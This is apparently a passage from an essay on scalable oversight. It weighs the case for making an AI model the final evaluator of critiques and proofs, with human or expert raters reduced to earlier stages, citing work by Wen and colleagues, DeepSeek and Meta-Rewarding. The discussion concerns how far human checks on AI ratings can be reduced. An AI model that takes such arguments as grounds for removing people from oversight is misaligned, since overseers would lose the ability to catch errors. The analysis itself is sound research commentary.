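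The argument for using a model as the final evaluator starts with the limits of the available people. On the harder English questions, Wen and colleagues' raters ended up slightly less accurate than the larger model's critiques they were checking, so a human rating at the top of such a process can make it worse. Experts would do better, but DeepSeek's experts took longer as the proofs improved, and in most fields a developer can't hire enough experts to rate every critique.

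Developers can also inspect a model's ratings in ways they rarely can with human ratings. They can rerun them, change one detail at a time, and test the model on thousands of planted errors for a few dollars. If a model passes these tests more often than the available people do, there seems to be little reason to give a person the final say on that kind of error. This argument is strongest for code and mathematics where the final check is a test or a known answer. It is weakest for advice, writing and research plans, where what counts as a flaw or a correct rating is a matter of opinion.

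Few of these systems rely on models alone. People rated something at an earlier stage, even for Meta-Rewarding, and the model extends their ratings to new cases. But those cases change as the policy improves, and the old ratings may be a poor guide to errors that no earlier model made. DeepSeek's last two rounds relied on automatic labels. New expert ratings of even a few hundred proofs from those rounds would have shown how far the earlier ratings still applied.
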